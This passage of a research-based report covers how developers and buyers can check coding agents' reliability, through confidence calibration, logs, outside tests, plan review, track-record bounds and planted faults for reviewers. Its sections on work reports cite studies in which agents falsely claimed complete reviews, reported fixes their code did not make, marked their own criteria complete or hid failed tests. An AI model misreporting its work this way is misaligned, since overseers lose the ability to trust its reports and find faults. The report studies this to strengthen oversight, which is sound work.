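| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The tests probably exaggerated the overconfidence, since OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. But broken tests can't explain all of it. Even if GPT-5.2-Codex had written correct patches for 30 broken tasks and the tests had wrongly rejected all of them, its true success rate would be 65 per cent, still below the average estimate it gave after finishing.

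The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad. Estimates made after the work had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Those made before the work did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, perhaps because seeing a plausible patch raised the model's estimate even when the patch was wrong. With only 100 tasks, though, the difference could be noise. Broken tests would have lowered these figures by marking some good patches as bad. The copies making the estimates could read the code but not run it, whereas a working agent could run tests before judging its patch.

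All three models were less confident in patches when asked to look for bugs. In one case, an ordinary review gave 85 per cent confidence in a patch that added a field to a search. The bug-finding review showed that a later step would leave the field out of the results, and gave 25 per cent confidence in the patch, which did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad patches about equally, so it improved calibration without helping to tell them apart. For the other two models, confidence fell more for bad patches, but that difference could be due to chance. Bug-finding reviews cost 52 cents each, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones, which is cheap enough to try if the developer reads the reported bugs as well as the percentage.

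Falling confidence during the work was no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters, but it fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A developer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have lost successful work too. The questions an agent asks are also weak evidence of whether its code will work. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, but those questions are about the request rather than its chance of success.

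### Better estimates from past results

Newer results are more encouraging. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, asked four models how confident they were in their patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. AUROC ranged from 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, well above what Kaddour and colleagues found. But the two studies used different models and problems, and in the newer one each model apparently wrote its patch in a single call instead of working through many steps. The result may therefore apply less to coding agents than to models judging a single piece of work.

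Zhang and colleagues then gave each model a record of its past tasks, with its confidence and result on each. For a new task, their method finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model had similar confidence and calculates its success rate on them. It also shows the model these cases, prompts it for a new estimate and averages that estimate with the success rate. If a model had reported 90 per cent confidence on similar tasks but succeeded on only 60 per cent of them, the record would lower its estimate.

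On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, the record raised AUROC from 0.59–0.79 to 0.83–0.89. Measuring agreement among ten attempts gave an AUROC of 0.74–0.80 and cost about ten times as much. Leaving out the 10 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on the rest by 5.4 percentage points. The record helped less on SWE-bench Verified, where it made almost no difference for Sonnet 4.6.

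Someone or something other than the model has to mark the past work in such a record. When the models marked their own work, the estimates were worse than with no marks at all, because the models passed the confident mistakes that the record was meant to reveal. A team could use test results or reviewers' decisions instead, though these also miss faults. Using another model's record usually lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, so a team would lose some of the benefit whenever it changed models.

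The timing of an estimate matters too. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 when the agents finished, but no confidence measure tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their earlier confidence was about an approach they no longer used. Coding agents also change approach, and their estimates during the work were weak in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. It is probably better to ask for an estimate when the agent has finished, and start again if the estimate is low, than to interrupt the agent halfway.

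Training may also help agents predict their own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small model learned to predict whether it would complete tasks in a text-based game, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, it could often tell which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. If coding agents learned the same way, their estimates would help a developer decide which tasks to hand over, but not choose among five patches for the same bug.

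Another approach is to predict success from a model's internal calculations instead of its answers. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found that this worked better on tasks using Bash, SQL and Python than methods based on the model's output. They used small models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Developers who use a commercial agent don't have that access, so its maker would have to provide the estimate.

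### When to act on an agent's estimate

It is safer to use an agent's confidence estimate as a reason to add a check than as a reason to skip one. A false warning about a routine change costs the online shop only a $20 check. But its payment code is worth checking unless the chance of a fault is below about 0.3 per cent. To skip that check safely, the shop would need an agent that reported at least 99.7 per cent confidence and was right that often. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99 per cent on average, but it succeeded on 22 per cent of the tasks.

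## What evidence could show deployers how reliable an agent is?

When an agent finishes a task, it usually gives the developer a short report of what it did and whether it worked. These reports are no more reliable than the agent's confidence estimates. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the agents' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of the reports. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its new code skipped every command that would have created them. Not all of the flagged reports were misleading, because a claim that went beyond the logs counted as unsupported even if it was true.

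Deployers therefore need evidence other than the agent's own account. For a single change, this can be a log, a test that someone else runs, or a plan to compare with the result. A team can also keep a record of past results, and buyers can ask agents' makers for figures that only they have.

### What the logs show

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files containing planted defects, and logged what the models read. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In four-fifths of these runs, the final response claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file. A list of the files each agent opened would have shown deployers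 which files it had skipped.

Agents' reports of failure seem more believable than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether agents could build other agents, nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine were reports of completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the logs. One model reported that its final program worked, but it had never run that version. A useful log therefore has to record which version of the code each test ran on.

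Working out afterwards what someone checked is harder than recording it at the time. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) had a model judge whether each pull request contained suitable evidence that the change worked. Its judgements matched the human consensus labels in only 4 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, and the two human raters hardly agreed with each other. Agents' pull requests scored better than people's, but much of the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for size, linked issues and the presence of tests. The scores probably depended partly on how well the pull requests presented the work. Software that logs each check as it happens would avoid this problem, and could also list the changed files that no test touched.

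### Tests from outside

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how much an outside test adds. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. The agents ran their own tests and submitted their work when they thought it was finished. Hidden tests then checked the work, but the agents didn't see the results.

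On average, agents completed 95 per cent of requests when they started from code that had passed the hidden tests, but only 51 per cent of whole chains of requests. Agents' own tests often missed mistakes, and the next request was about twice as likely to fail after a missed mistake. When the researchers told agents that a request had failed, without saying what was wrong, and let them try one repair, the share of completed chains rose to 59 per cent. Models were poor substitutes for the hidden tests, because they were right only 53 per cent of the time when asked whether a finished piece of code was correct.

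### Explanations and sources

An explanation can make people accept advice whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people who judged reviews or answered logic questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones, and did not clearly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone. The effect varied by task, and on book reviews people with explanations did slightly better when the AI was wrong.

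Links to sources worked better in an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The 308 participants answered factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The last column of the table averages their accuracy over right and wrong AI answers.

| What the AI gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's final accuracy |
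|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Only showing sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, and adding an explanation undid most of that benefit. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't, though people who open sources may be more careful anyway.

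Neither experiment involved code, but *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem among 86 Python programmers. They judged assertions, which are short statements of what a function's result must satisfy. They recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations did not help overall, and poor ones increased confidence. If 10 per cent of assertions were wrong, keeping only those that these programmers accepted would reduce that share to about 7 per cent.

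For code, a source could be a link to the line, bug report or documentation page that a claim depends on. The link helps only if the developer opens it, so a few links to the riskiest assumptions may be more useful than dozens.

### Waypoint: a plan to compare with the result

An agent's plan can be evidence of its reliability if someone compares it with the finished code. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a tool for this comparison, built after interviews with ten practitioners, six of whom said they skimmed or rushed through agents' plans. In Waypoint, a plan lists the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, the options it rejected and what it couldn't inspect. Each stage of the plan ends with criteria that either a command or a person can check. Developers can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a criterion, and the agent starts coding only after they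 accept the plan.

Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on. They planned one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, in varying order. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without help. Ratings in the table are out of 5.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 18.0 min | 8.2 min |
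| Requests, questions and comments | 83 | 54 |
| Of these, requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Of these, corrections to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Felt in control | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Could judge the plan's assumptions | 3.81 | 3.13 |
| Would let the agent carry out the plan unchanged | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Developers' commitments kept | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $4.15 | $3.29 |

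Developers sent plans back for revision 21 times with each tool, but with Waypoint they made more requests and spent less effort on the plan's layout. Nearly all their requests about the plan's content were either met in the accepted version or answered. However, they made no comments in 7 of the 32 sessions.

A commitment was something a developer had asked for that appeared in the accepted plan, such as a test or a 30-day limit on keeping deleted bookmarks. Six of the seven broken commitments in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. One developer had asked for a final check of the work against every requirement, but the agent never did it.

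All 32 results that agents produced with a plan passed all the researchers' tests, as did 16 more produced without one. But one agent with an ordinary plan wrote only the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes. The tests didn't cover those changes, so only a comparison with the plan revealed that they were missing.

The difference in kept commitments is promising but not conclusive. The commitments came from only 13 developers and differed in kind between the tools. The researchers who built Waypoint also judged whether agents had kept their commitments. Waypoint's agents had instructions to work through the criteria one by one, so the improvement may have come more from those instructions than from better review by developers.

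The study also does not show that Waypoint helps people reject bad plans. Developers trusted it more and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. Explanations can raise acceptance without improving judgement, and the researchers could have tested whether Waypoint does this by putting known mistakes in some of the plans. Waypoint's completion records also need an outside check, because the agents themselves marked as complete all 161 criteria they could test.

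### How many clean tasks are enough?

A team that uses an agent every week can record its results by project and type of task. If the agent has completed *n* tasks without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. This bound comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of such a run if the true failure rate is *p*, to 5 per cent and solving for *p*.

| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
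|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Completing 60 tasks without a failure supports a claim that the agent fails less than 5 per cent of the time, and completing 300 supports a claim of less than 1 per cent. *Truthgate* (2026) applied the same reasoning to a small model that never hid a failed test in 36 runs, and concluded only that the rate was probably below about 8 per cent. A single failure in *n* tasks raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so a team would then need around 95 tasks to support a claim of less than 5 per cent.

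In the online shop example, checking a change to the payment code was worthwhile unless the fault rate was below about 0.3 per cent. The shop would need more than 1,000 fault-free payment changes to support a rate that low. If only 5 per cent of tasks involve payments, that would take more than 20,000 tasks, so in practice the shop should keep checking payment changes.

The rule also works only if the team's checks find every fault. If they find 70 per cent of faults, 60 apparently clean tasks support an upper bound of about 7 per cent on the failure rate, not 5. The team must also decide in advance when to start counting. If it waits for a run of 60 clean tasks, it has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing one within 500 tasks, even when the agent fails 5 per cent of the time.

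### When the record stops applying

A different mix of tasks can change an agent's overall failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose it fails on 1 per cent of small fixes and 10 per cent of larger changes. If 95 per cent of its tasks are small fixes, it fails about 1.5 per cent of the time overall. If the team starts giving it equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 5.5 per cent. Keeping separate records for each type of task would avoid this problem but leave less data for each type. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, and they are split evenly among six types, the records support only the claim that its failure rate on each type is below 6 per cent.

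An agent's reliability can also change with how closely it is supervised. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5 per cent of requests when no earlier request in the chain had failed, but 78.1 per cent when three or more had. A team that corrects each fault before the next task will record a success rate close to 96.5 per cent. If the team then stops checking because the rate is so high, the rate may fall towards 78.1 per cent.

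The record is weaker evidence for a new model because the old results came from a different system. They may still show which tasks are hard, since Cuadron and Gupta found that stronger models mostly solved the same requests as weaker ones, plus some more. But the team has to start the bound again. It could do this faster by keeping 60 past tasks with reliable tests and running each new model on them, as long as the model can't see the old solutions. These runs would quickly reveal a serious decline, but not a rare new fault.

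### What buyers should ask for

Most buyers have no track record to consult before choosing an agent, so they depend on published results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an average success rate does not show whether an agent gets the same result each time, handles reworded requests, can predict its own failures and avoids serious harm. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability in this broader sense had improved much less than accuracy.

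Their measure of repeat consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Deployers need to see it alongside the success rate, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score.

Cuadron and Gupta's results show what the average can hide. They ran every chain eight times with each model.

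| Model | Average share of chains completed | Completed at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 83.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 77.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash have similar averages, but Astra's failures recurred more often on the same chains. A buyer with good tests could run GLM several times and keep an output that passes. A buyer who wants to learn which tasks not to give the agent might prefer Astra.

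System cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a model's tests and risks, now cover some of these problems. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour seen in coding. These results are useful warnings, but they come from the developer's own tests or traffic, so a buyer can't use them to determine how often a model will break a database migration in the buyer's project.

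A more useful report would give success rates for each type of task, along with the number of tasks, the results of repeated attempts and a count of failures at each level of harm. It should also say how much help people gave the agent and which version they used. A human baseline would help too, because without one a buyer might take failures in an agent's code as a reason to prefer human-written code, even if human-written code fails more often. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) tested programs written by agents and comparable ones written by people on random input, and the agents' programs failed less often.

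Only the makers of agents can measure the rarest failures. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that an agent deletes a database in fewer than one session in 10,000 takes about 30,000 sessions without a deletion. Few buyers will have that many sessions, but Anthropic analysed 400,000 in one study. Its published comparison of serious harm covered only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so buyers can't calculate a rate for all sessions. Publishing that rate, with an estimate of how much harm the safety systems miss, would probably help buyers more than another benchmark score.

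### Planting faults to test reviewers

A team's track record is only as reliable as the checks behind it. To measure those checks, the team can have someone add known faults to a sample of ordinary pull requests and then count how many the reviewers find. The sample should also include sound changes, as Kaufman and colleagues included correct assertions, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

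The results can also help estimate how many real faults reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers find 70 of 100 planted faults and, over the same period, 14 real ones. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, there were probably about 20, and reviewers missed 6. That assumption may well be wrong, since a planted fault such as a reversed condition is easier to spot than a real one such as a misunderstood request. Planting faults that once reached customers would make the test more realistic.

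A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many faults reviewers catch. If they find 7 out of 10 planted faults, their true detection rate could be from about 35 to 93 per cent. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. But at 20 minutes per review, 100 planted faults would take more than 33 hours to review, not counting the time needed to create them. A small team might need a year to review that many, and its agent would probably have changed by then.

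Planted faults can also do harm. A reviewer might approve one, so the system has to block the change from being merged, just as Anthropic made its planted commands harmless. Reviewers may feel tricked, especially if managers use the results to rank them. It is fairer to tell them that some changes will contain planted faults, without saying which, but they may then review more carefully than usual, which would make the team's checks look better than they are.
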